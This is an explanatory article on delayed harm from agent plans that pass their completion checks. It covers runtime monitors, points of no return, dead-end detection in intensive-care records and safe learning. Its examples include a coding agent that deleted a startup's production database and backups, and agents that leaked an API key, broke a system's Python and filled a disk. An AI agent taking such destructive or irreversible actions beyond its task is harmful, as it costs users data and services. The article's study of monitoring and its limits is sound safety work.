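# Delayed Harm from Plans That Appear to Succeed

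## How a plan can pass its check before its effects are over

Delayed harm is harm that a plan causes but that nobody can observe until after the plan has passed the check on whether it reached its goal. For example, a company tells an agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions by itself) to free disk space on a server. On day 0, the agent deletes a directory of old logs. A script confirms that there is enough free space and marks the task as done. The company keeps its backups for thirty days, so the last copy of the logs expires on day 30. On day 90, an auditor asks for the logs, and the company no longer has them.

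*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a safety filter for agents that operate computers, gives almost the same example, in which an agent cleans up logs and later audits can no longer trace what happened. The paper calls this a long-term risk, meaning that an action looks reasonable when the agent takes it but has bad consequences later. Its example has no dates, but the timing matters a good deal, because in the earlier example an administrator could still have restored the logs on day 10 but nobody could on day 40.

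A plan can reach its goal, pass every check at the time, and still cause harm. One possible case is enough to show this, and the logs are such a case. But the example does not settle the harder questions of when this happens, why sensible checks let such plans through, and whether the agent or its evaluators could detect the harm, either before the agent acts or afterwards.

### States, actions and rewards

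Much of the technical work on these questions uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook describes in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its environment, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each combination of next state s′ and reward r, given the current state s and action a. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

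In a Markov model, the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. For the server, the number of free gigabytes is not enough. Two servers with equal free space can have different futures if one still has its logs in backup and the other lost them yesterday. A proper state would list which files exist, which copies survive, when each copy expires, and probably whether anyone will ask for them. No real agent sees all of that, so researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent has to act on incomplete observations of the state.

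The model itself has plenty of room for delay. The textbook's *Introduction* names delayed reward as one of the two most important distinguishing features of reinforcement learning (trial-and-error search is the other), and adds that a correct choice has to take indirect, delayed consequences into account. Whether a given consequence counts, though, depends on where somebody ends the sum. Many tasks have a natural end, and one run from start to end is an episode. In the simplest version the agent tries to maximise the total

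G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ,

where each R is the reward at one step and n is the last step. After step n, by the textbook's convention, the process enters a state that leads only to itself and yields a reward of zero for ever.

Suppose that freeing the disk space earns 1 point and failing the audit loses 20. An episode that stops on day 0 scores +1, and one that runs to day 90 scores −19, although the agent did the same thing in both. By convention, every reward after an episode's last step counts as zero. This is harmless in chess, where nothing follows checkmate, but a server keeps running after the task ends. A plan's evaluation window is the period whose events can affect the verdict on it, and a window that closes on day 0 leaves out the failed audit.

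The window usually closes with a completion test, which checks at a given time whether the plan has reached its goal. Anthropic's engineering notes on evaluating agents give the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the environment at the end of the trial. *OpenApps* (2025), a set of simulated apps for testing agents, applies the same idea with a function that returns "yes" when the app's state meets all the target conditions and "no" otherwise. The script that measures free disk space is also a completion test. Such tests are clearly better than taking the agent's word for it, and they are usually right about whether the goal has been reached.

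Most public benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare agents, work in a similar way. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that most benchmarks for command-line agents score only the final state of the environment. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that tasks with a defined end stop as soon as the agent meets the goal, even in a benchmark that keeps an agent busy for 12 to 72 hours at a time. It criticizes such tasks for failing to measure skills like recovering from unexpected failures, but the same cut-off also leaves any later damage out of the score. Even when an agent works on a task for three days, the evaluation can end as soon as it finishes.

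### Four times and their orders

Four times are enough to describe a case of delayed harm.

| Time | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent takes the step that leads to the harm | Day 0 |
| Completion test | A person or a program checks whether the plan has reached its goal | Day 0, just after the deletion |
| Point of no return | From here on, no available action can prevent the harm | Day 30 |
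| Surfacing time | Somebody could observe the harm for the first time | Day 90 |

The dates depend on how one defines the harm. Here it is the company's failure to produce its records when the auditor asks. Someone else could define it as the permanent loss of the logs, which happened on day 30, when anyone looking for a copy could have found that none existed. Both definitions are defensible, but an evaluator has to choose one before assigning dates.

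The action comes first because it starts the process, and the point of no return can't come after the surfacing time because nobody can prevent a harm that is already visible. Two of these three events may coincide. The same order holds for a harm that grows, such as a slow leak, if each part is treated as a separate harm, since people can see the early part and still stop the rest. The completion test is the only one of the four events whose place in the order can vary, because it can happen at any time after the action. The effect of its timing is easiest to see by keeping the other events of the example fixed and moving the test.

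If the test is run on day 100, after the auditor's visit, the harm is already visible, and any test that examines the records at all will fail the plan. This is an ordinary failure. A careless test might still pass the plan, but not because the harm was delayed.

A real example of an ordinary failure happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider. Customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who were arriving to pick up their cars. Jacobs (2026) explains in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same volume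 as the live data, so one deletion removed both. A backup from three months earlier survived, and the company began rebuilding the missing months from payment histories, calendars and emails. Any data it could not rebuild became unrecoverable during the nine seconds the deletion took.

That deletion was much worse than the one in the logs example, but it could hardly have passed for a success for long, because the rental firms relied on the data for their daily business. People open old logs only when they need them. How soon a loss is noticed seems to depend less on its size than on when someone next needs what was lost.

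If the company moves the test back to day 0, before the point of no return, the script still reports the disk space correctly and the harm is still preventable. Anyone who thinks of the auditor within thirty days can restore the logs from backup. But a pass gives people a reason to stop thinking about the task, so the company closes the ticket and the thirty days go by without anyone knowing that there was something to do.

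If the test runs on day 45, the point of no return has passed but the auditor has not yet called. The harm is already certain when the script reports success. People can still limit the damage, for instance by warning the auditor early, but they cannot get the records back. This usually happens without a late test. If the company had kept no backups, the deletion itself would have been the point of no return, and a test one second later would have been too late. In this example, the time left to recover the records depends on the company's backup schedule, which the agent did not set and may never have seen.

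Some formal work on delayed harm uses fewer dates. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) studies platforms that recommend content, where a harmful post increases engagement now but leads to fines or users leaving later. The model computes a harm signal at each step from what happened over the last D steps, where D is fixed. This suits a platform that repeatedly shows similar content, because a late signal can still change how the platform treats the next exposure, and Hiremath is concerned that the same harm will recur once the penalty for it has faded. The model is a poor fit for a single deletion. If the harm appears 90 days after a company deletes its records, the lag is the same whether the company keeps backups for thirty days or has none, but only with backups could it have restored the records during the first thirty days.

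### Three reasons why a check misses harm

Delay is only one possible explanation when a plan passes its test but causes harm. The harm may not have happened by the time of the test, it may have happened where nobody looked, or somebody may have seen or foreseen it and misjudged it. People tend to confuse these explanations, which call for different remedies.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, describes an agent that successfully pushed a code repository to GitLab, a site that hosts code. The agent did not notice that one of the files contained an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. The push itself leaked the key, and a test that searched the repository for keys would have found it immediately. By the definition above, the leak is not delayed harm, because somebody could have observed it when the test ran,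 even if nobody did. A stranger using the key a month later would be a different case. The remedy for the leak is to check more widely at the same moment. *OpenApps* partly does this by giving its reward function access to the complete state of the app at every step, which makes unwanted extra actions easier to detect. But that access covers only the app's state at that step, not effects that appear a month later.

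Another long-term risk that Chen and colleagues describe may also belong here. An agent setting up a project changed the Python version for the whole machine to get the code running, when it could have created a separate environment for the project. The code ran, but the change broke package managers and important services that depended on the old version, and the repair could require reinstalling the system. Chen and colleagues put this in the same class as the cleaned logs. If the breakage began as soon as the version changed, which seems likely, running the package manager once would have revealed it. With the cleaned logs, no command on day 0 could reveal that an audit would fail on day 90.

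Another agent in *OSWorld 2.0* noticed that the machine had only about 398 MB of disk space left, but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task, which filled the disk completely and risked crashing the system. A wider search would not have helped, because the agent already knew how much space was left and misjudged what that meant.

An agent can also misjudge an action when no single observation looks alarming, which *SEAM* (2026) is designed to test. The instruction and each screen are harmless on their own. The harm becomes apparent only when the agent combines a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between them, all found on separate pages. It is as if one page gave a guest's allergy, another the ingredients of a dish, and a third the seating plan that connects the two. Each task has a twin in which a different fact about the object makes the action safe,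 so an agent cannot do well by refusing everything. An agent that fails such a task may already have seen all the relevant information by its last step. In that case, it failed to combine what it had seen, and waiting would not have shown it anything new.

The logs are different from all of these because there was no harm to find on day 0, however widely anyone searched. The company could still answer an auditor then. A careful inspector could have found the deletion, the thirty-day limit on backups and any rule the company had on how long to keep its records, and concluded that trouble was likely. But that would have been a forecast, and forecasts can miss harm or predict harm that never happens. This one would have been wrong if the auditor never asked, or if a copy of the logs turned up on an old laptop.

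## Why reaching a goal can be confirmed and harmlessness cannot

On day 0, a script can prove that the agent has freed enough disk space, but it cannot prove that nobody will ever need the deleted logs. That second claim covers all future time, so running a script on day 45 or day 400 would not prove it either, however careful the testers were.

The reason comes from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that deals with checking a system while it runs. A program called a monitor follows the run step by step and gives a verdict on whether it meets a stated requirement. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), explain that the runs of such systems are typically infinite in theory, but the monitor only ever observes a finite beginning, called a prefix. Anything that could follow the prefix is called a continuation.

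### Safety and liveness properties

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Lamport distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In Lamport's main example of a safety property, two processes share a buffer, and the sender must never put a message into the buffer when it is full. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually stops if its input is correct. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a safety property can forbid anything, harmful or not.

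Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined both safety and liveness. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy P, so the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and the violation is permanent. P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies P, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen.

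If a record counts as needed when somebody asks for it, then "no needed record is ever missing" is a safety property, because a single violation makes it permanently false. If the auditor asks for the logs on day 90 and the company has none, finding a copy on day 91 doesn't make the claim true. "The disk is eventually below 70% full" is a liveness property, because however full the disk is today, someone could still clear it tomorrow.

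Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The company presumably wants the disk cleared and no needed record ever missing, which combines the two claims above. The completion test on day 0 checks only whether the disk is cleared.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, worked out what a monitor can conclude from a prefix. (LTL, linear temporal logic, is a notation for claims about what happens over time.) Given a finite run u and a requirement φ, their monitor answers

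- true, if every continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it.

A prefix is good for φ if the verdict on it is "true", and bad if the verdict is "false". As soon as the script measures 69%, the run so far is a good prefix for "eventually below 70%", because the disk has been below 70% once even if it fills up again on day 5. "No needed record is ever missing" has bad prefixes, such as the first ninety days of the example, but no good ones, because the logic alone always allows a continuation in which somebody asks for a record that is gone. On a harmless run, the monitor for this claim therefore outputs "inconclusive" at every step.

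Observers can refute safety properties, but they cannot confirm every liveness property. For example, "the disk drops below 70% again and again, for ever" is a liveness property that no finite run can confirm or refute. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no further observation, however long, could lead to a verdict of true or false, and every prefix is ugly for this claim. An observer can confirm "eventually below 70%" because every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, which makes it what they call a co-safety property.

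| Claim about the server | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The disk is eventually below 70% full | Yes | No |
| No needed record is ever missing | No | Yes |
| No needed record is missing during the first 90 days | Yes, once the 90 days are over | Yes |
| The disk drops below 70% again and again, for ever | No | No |

The asymmetry depends on the wording of the goal. If the company had told the agent to keep the disk below 70% from now on, success would be as hard to confirm as harmlessness, because the disk could still fill up next year. Completion tests work well because most check goals the agent needs to reach only once.

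Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts gives misleading results, because testers need to know whether a requirement is really true or could still be violated. Completion tests usually have just two verdicts, pass and fail. A pass on the free-space test means the requirement is true. If an engineer adds a day-0 check that no needed record is missing, a pass means only "inconclusive so far", but both passes look the same on the screen.

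Further watching can still be useful after an inconclusive verdict. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) stresses that a prefix can be inconclusive without being "ugly", which means that no finite continuation could produce a conclusive verdict. The log deletion is inconclusive but not ugly, because someone who keeps watching the server may well find out that it caused harm, even though they can't confirm that it was harmless.

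### The shared-run argument

A verdict given at some moment depends only on the run up to that moment. That run has at least two possible continuations, one with the harm and one without, and the verdict is the same for both. If the verdict is "harmless", it is wrong for one of them, so a monitor that never makes mistakes cannot give it. Bauer and colleagues use the same step when they prove their monitor correct, showing that whenever it outputs "inconclusive", one continuation satisfies the requirement and another violates it.

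Suppose two companies' agents delete the same logs on day 0. An auditor visits one company on day 90, and nobody ever visits the other. Before day 90, the two servers have identical histories, so any test based only on those histories gives both companies the same result.

The argument rules out only certainty that a plan is harmless, and only when its premises hold, which is not always. It does not show that harm is likely, or even more likely than after any other deletion. A tester who accepts an occasional mistake can call plans harmless and be right nearly every time.

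The weakest premise is that a verdict depends only on the run so far. Evaluators normally know something about how the system works, and that knowledge can rule out some continuations. Bollig gives the example of a system that produces the signal p for a while, then either r or e exactly once, and then only p forever. The signal e means that an error has occurred. While the monitor has received only p, it must return "inconclusive". Once it receives r, no error can follow, so it returns "true" after a finite run. A monitor with no information about the system would have to stay inconclusive, because it could not rule out a later e.

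For the same reason, some actions have no harmful continuation of the kind in question. If the agent had deleted only a cache that another program rebuilds every night, an evaluator who knew this could rule out a missing record on day 0. The premise should therefore require two continuations that are compatible with both the run and what the evaluator knows. Any confirmation of harmlessness is then only as reliable as that knowledge. An evaluator whose model of the server leaves out auditors would wrongly confirm that deleting the logs is harmless. Bollig also warns of the opposite error, in which a model with deliberate gaps includes runs that could never happen, so checking against it raises false alarms.

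Knowing a system's possible steps can be enough to prove that something never happens, without watching the system run. Lamport proved that the sender never overfills the buffer by showing that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. He had to show that the program starts in a permitted state and that every step from a permitted state leads to another permitted state. If both hold, no run of any length can break the rule. Model checking, which examines all the runs of a model before the system starts, also gives verdicts on infinite runs.

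Lamport's method also checks whether one process makes false a fact that another relies on, since proving each process correct by itself is not enough. Suppose the rule on the server is that at least one copy of every log must exist. The agent's deletion of the live logs satisfies this rule because a backup remains, and the backup schedule satisfies it as long as the live logs are there when an old copy expires. Two engineers who each examined one process could therefore both approve. A proof that covers both processes fails, because the deletion relies on a backup that the schedule will remove on day 30. This proof can reveal the problem before the auditor does, but only if someone thought to include the backup schedule.

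A bounded claim escapes the argument in another way. When day 90 is over, no continuation can change what happened in the first 90 days, so "no harm within 90 days" gets a definite verdict. Bauer and colleagues extend their three verdicts to requirements with real deadlines, such as an acknowledgement within five time units of every request. Each request then gets its answer after five units at most, but the rule about all requests remains open for as long as new ones can arrive. Likewise, a company can settle whether one cleanup caused harm within 90 days and still never confirm that all its future cleanups will pass. The bound also has to be long enough. In the example, "no harm within 60 days" is true and not much use to the company on day 90. (How long to watch is a practical question for the checks that follow completion.)

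Some prohibitions end with an event instead of a date. Bauer and colleagues describe a C++ program in which no thread, a strand of work that runs alongside others, may start before the program has finished initialising. If initialisation finishes before any thread starts, the monitor reports "true" and can stop. Similarly, if a rule forbade any log from disappearing before the auditor had signed off the year, the company could confirm compliance on the day of the signature.

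Every "never" is bounded in practice, since no server runs forever, but nobody knows on day 0 which day will be the server's last, and the verdict stays open until then. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), a paper on the same three verdicts, argues for keeping infinite runs as the standard of meaning, even for monitors that can observe only finite ones.

### Hidden states that look the same

So far the monitor has seen everything that had happened, and only the future was unknown, but often it sees less. Suppose two servers both displayed "backup completed" last night, but one has an intact backup and the other has an empty file. When the agents delete the live logs, both screens still show the same messages. The servers already differ on day 0, so even the verdict "the logs are recoverable now" would be wrong for one of them if it were based on the messages alone. Opening the backup file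 would reveal the difference, whereas no file on either server would have distinguished the two companies.

Bollig uses four small systems to show how much can depend on what an observer sees. In each system, an error may occur that the observer cannot see directly.

In one system, the error is followed by one more ordinary signal and then by a visible change, so the observer learns of it two steps later. In a second, the step with the error looks blank, so the observer learns of it immediately. In a third, runs with and without the error look identical forever. Setting a deadline is hardest in the fourth, where every error eventually leads to a visible change, but the change can take arbitrarily long. However many days an evaluator waits, some run with an error will still look normal.

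A run can look normal to the evaluator indefinitely even though someone else can see harm. If a customer loses a refund because the company can no longer find the order in its logs, the customer knows about the harm, but a monitor on the server will never register it. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that have incomplete information. One of them means that the outcome is unknown but the monitor will never detect a violation. This verdict is more accurate than "true" when the monitor has no data on what happened to the customer.

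### A limit that remains with full information

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no general procedure can calculate in advance whether a program will cause harm, even given the program's complete code and a complete description of its input. The paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, but the core of the proof applies to programs in general.

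A general test for harm, Harm(R, D), would have to take any program R and any input D, always finish, and correctly determine whether running R on D will harm humans. The proof that no such procedure can exist compares this task with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide this correctly for all programs.

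Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program that takes an arbitrary program T and an input I. The constructed program first runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot hurt anyone, and then, if T stops, carries out an operation that harms humans. It is therefore harmful exactly when T stops. If Harm existed, anybody could find out whether T stops by using it to check whether the constructed program is harmful. No procedure can determine this for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

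The harm in this proof is an extreme case of delayed harm. It occurs only after T stops, and no method can determine in advance, for every T, whether or when that will happen. An evaluator can still check for harm before a fixed deadline. To learn whether the constructed program does any harm within its first million steps, the evaluator can run T in isolation for a million steps and see whether it has stopped.

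The theorem also allows other checks. If a model has finitely many states, a computer can search all the reachable states for harmful ones. The search is certain to end, but it may take far too long. A server with 300 files, each either present or deleted, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Evaluators can also settle for a conservative check, which approves a program only if it can show that the program is harmless. In a simple language where only one command can cause harm and no program can rewrite itself, a checker could reject every program that contains that command. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject the program from the proof even when T runs forever and so no harm follows. The theorem implies that such a checker must make mistakes, but its only mistakes are rejections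 of harmless programs.

Researchers dispute how much the theorem matters for real systems. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that approximate answers with a small error rate are possible. They doubt that restrictions could help with a superintelligent machine, which they assume can simulate any program and takes the state of the world as input. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, rejects that assumption. It argues that developers want to know about particular programs, and that they could build even a very capable system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. It compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

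CSER's argument is stronger for any system whose designers can choose what it may run, although coding agents, which write and execute their own code, come closer to the case Alfonseca and colleagues have in mind. CSER also concedes that programs may have consequences nobody can predict in practice. Deleting the logs is a good example. The command is one line long and certain to stop, and any engineer could say exactly what it does to the disk. But the evaluator on day 0 is missing a fact about an auditor that no analysis of the command would reveal.

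## When harm is settled before it is visible

On day 40, nothing on the company's server looks wrong, but nobody can recover the logs. LaValle's planning textbook gives a faster example in *The region of inevitable collision*. A robotic vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. It will crash in less than a tenth of a second, and no steering or braking can prevent it. The company is in the same situation for sixty days, from day 30 to day 90.

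Someone with a good enough model can find such conditions in advance by starting from the harm and working backwards.

### The backward computation

The method starts with the set of harmful states, U₀. It then adds every state in which all the available actions lead into the set, and repeats this with the larger set:

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ {s : every action available in s leads to a state in Uₖ}.

Uₖ is the set of states from which harm will occur within k steps whatever anyone does. In a model with finitely many states, this set eventually stops growing as k increases, and the final set U contains every state from which nobody can avoid the harm. The point of no return is the moment when the system enters U. A state is outside U if at least one available action leaves the harm avoidable, even if all the others lead to it.

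In the server example, each step is one day, and the state records the day and which copies of the logs exist. Suppose for now that the auditor is certain to ask for the logs on day 90. Until day 30, the backup exists, and the company can either restore the logs or wait. From day 30 on, nothing the company can do will produce a copy.

U₀ contains one state, day 90 without a copy. The first round adds day 89 without a copy, because every action there leads to day 90 without a copy. The second round adds day 88, and so on until the sixtieth round adds day 30. On day 29 the backup still exists. Waiting leads into the set but restoring the logs does not, so day 29 stays out and the computation ends.

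When harm becomes settled depends on which actions the model includes and whose actions count. If an engineer's old laptop holds a copy of the logs and the model includes searching it, the logs are still recoverable on day 40. An agent that loses access to the backups when its task ends cannot restore anything on day 10, but an administrator can.

Researchers often start instead with all the harmless states, as in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018). They remove every state that has no action leading back into the remaining set, then repeat. According to *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the states left after k rounds are those from which someone can avoid harm for the next k steps.

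If there are infinitely many possible actions, a state may survive every round even though harm is eventually unavoidable. Suppose the company may postpone the audit once, by any number of days. It can stay safe for any given number of days by choosing a long enough delay, but every delay ends, so it cannot stay safe forever. Wang and Zhang prove that the method finds exactly the states from which harm can be avoided forever if, among other conditions, the set of actions is closed and bounded, which excludes an unlimited choice of delays.

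### When the outcome depends on chance

In reality the auditor may never ask for the logs, and the backup file may turn out to be damaged. Each state then gets a number instead of a yes or no, namely the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from there. Wang and Zhang write V^π(s) for the probability that harm ever occurs if the system starts in state s and the agent follows policy π. V\*(s) is the lowest such probability over all policies. If the problem has a last day, anyone with a model can compute V\* backwards. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 in a harmless final state, and in every other state

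V\*(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′).

That is, for each action, take the average of V\* over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and keep the lowest average.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the auditor will ask for the logs and a 95% chance that the backup is readable. On day 40, V\* is 0.4, because nothing the company does affects whether the auditor asks. On day 10, the company can still try to restore the logs, so harm occurs only if the backup is unreadable and the auditor asks. V\* is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

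On day 30, V\* jumps from 2% to 40%, and no later action can bring it down. So it still makes sense to call day 30 the point of no return, even though the harm never happens in six cases out of ten.

### The best response and the actual one

Using V\* means assuming that somebody responds as well as possible, which is often wrong for delayed harm. On day 10 the harm is still easy to prevent, but nobody is going to prevent it because the agent has stopped and the company has closed the ticket.

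The backward computation can show this if the model includes only the action the company will actually take, which is to wait. The company then has no action on day 29 that avoids the harm, so the sixty-first round adds day 29 to the set, and the ninetieth round adds day 0. Under this assumption, the harm was settled as soon as the agent deleted the logs and stopped, thirty days before the point of no return.

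The table gives the probability of harm under three responses, using the figures above. In the middle row, there is a 1% chance each day that somebody notices the missing logs and tries to restore them. From day 10, twenty days remain, and the chance that nobody notices in that time is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Response | From day 0 | From day 10 | From day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody tries to restore the logs at once | 2% | 2% | 40% |
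| Somebody may notice, with a 1% chance each day | 30% | 33% | 40% |
| Nobody does anything | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Work on safe reinforcement learning has mostly addressed the opposite mistake. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, argue that earlier methods made agents too cautious because they judged a state by the policy that performs the task, so agents avoided states from which a better policy could easily recover. They instead judge states by a policy trained only to minimise the safety cost. This suits a system that can switch to the safe policy when it is in danger, but it is too optimistic for the server, where nobody will switch. An evaluator needs both V\* and the probability of harm under the actual policy. If V\* is low and the probability under the actual policy is high, raising the alarm is worthwhile. If both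 are high, the alarm comes too late to do more than limit the damage.

### Viability kernels, inevitable collisions and dead-ends

Three fields developed versions of this idea for different purposes. The oldest version, the viability kernel, is the set of starting states from which someone can keep a system within acceptable limits forever. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) credits the concept to Aubin (1991). *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls everything outside this set the unviability kernel, which includes states that have not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing.

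In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move. According to LaValle's textbook, these states are roughly the collisions themselves at low speeds, but the region they occupy grows dramatically with speed. A shorter backup period similarly enlarges the region for the server. If the company kept backups for only five days, the region would begin on day 5.

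These sets are hard to compute exactly, and errors in either direction cause problems. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that methods which divide the states into a grid can label unsafe states as safe. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues describe the opposite problem, that so many states in a crowd could be inevitable collision states that a robot would have to keep stopping. They instead estimate a collision probability for each state.

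*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) is about agents that waste much of their training in situations where no action can make a difference any more. Fatemi and colleagues define a dead-end as a state from which every path reaches an undesired final state with probability 1, after a finite but possibly random number of steps. The agent receives a signal when it reaches the undesired final state, but they stress that it may receive none when it enters the dead-end, possibly long before. Likewise, the server's backup system sends no alert on day 30, because it is deleting an old file on schedule.

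When every action has a fixed result, failure is inevitable from any state outside the viability kernel, so such a state is much like a dead-end. When results depend on chance, a state can be outside the kernel without being a dead-end. In Wang and Zhang's version, the kernel contains the states where V\* is 0, whereas a dead-end has a V\* of 1. Day 10, at 2%, and day 40, at 40%, are neither in the kernel nor dead-ends. An evaluator who used only these two labels would put both days in the same class, although restoring the logs would very probably work on day 10 and is impossible on day 40.

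### Dead-ends in intensive-care records

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) looked for states in which a patient will die whatever treatments follow. They used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The records gave 44 measurements per patient for each four-hour period. Each treatment combined one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, giving 25 options.

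Fatemi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value of each treatment, with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else and no discounting. With these rewards, the optimal value of a treatment is minus the lowest achievable probability of death after it, so the network estimates V\* for each possible first step. They cross-checked it with a second network that used a reward of +1 for recovery. They also derived a rule for avoiding treatments from the exact values. If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with at least 80% probability, a policy that follows the rule chooses it at most 20% of the time.

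The test set contained 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. Among those who died, the method marked more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. A red flag, the stronger of two warnings, lasted more than eight hours in 32.6% of those who died and 0.5% of survivors.

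These flags separated the two groups well, but they did not prove that death was unavoidable. A true dead-end has a value of −1. The first network's threshold for a red flag was −0.25, and it applied to the median treatment, not the best one. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a flag as an exact dead-end. They had not tested the method at a second hospital or asked clinicians to review the flagged treatments, and they left questions of cause and effect to later work.

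The recorded deaths also include cases where patients asked for treatment to stop or staff disconnected life support. These cases are weak evidence about what the best treatment could have achieved, so a model trained on them might class a recoverable patient as lost.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents a method that uses the average of the worst outcomes a treatment might have, whereas the 2021 method used the average of all outcomes. It also penalises high value estimates for treatments that the records do not support. On 6,188 patients from a newer database, the new method raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the 2021 method. The probability of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor rose from 0.66 to 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5.

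Adding only the penalty to the old method gave 0.77, so most of the improvement did not require the focus on worst outcomes. Warnings also came earlier for survivors by a similar margin, which suggests that part of the gain in time came from an alarm that goes off more easily. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims and say that nobody has thoroughly validated the method for real use.

Wang and Zhang's more recent method learns viability kernels from recorded data. In each round, a network learns which states have a recorded action that leads safely into the previous round's set. The resulting policies stayed within the average cost limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. But their proof that the method recovers safe states from data assumes that each action has a fixed result and that the data include enough examples of the safe action. If nobody at the company had ever restored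 a backup, the method could classify day 10 as lost even though a restoration would work.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

The medical studies drew on records of mistakes that had already happened to other people. An agent without such records has to try actions and see what happens. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and no information about which is which. Whatever rule it uses for its first choice, there is a version of the problem in which it goes to Hell at least half the time, and it can't use what it learns there because the outcome is permanent.

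Most guarantees in learning theory avoid this problem by assuming that somebody resets the agent regularly or that the agent can always make up for its errors later. Some compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, and so does a company that handles day 40 as well as anyone could without the logs.

Delay makes trial and error even less suitable. If the first audit comes after ninety days, an agent that cleans one server a day could repeat the same mistake on ninety servers before the audit reveals it.

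*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what they would do in the current situation. The agent tries to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, nearly as well as the mentor does, while asking less and less often. The paper first shows that any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is, in some situations, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even though the mentor never would.

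The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and fewer than 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. If the constant that limits the harm from an error is 1, each wrong guess adds only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average. But about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

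Asking for help works under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and an action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then follow what it has learned in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. As the run gets longer, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn a high reward.

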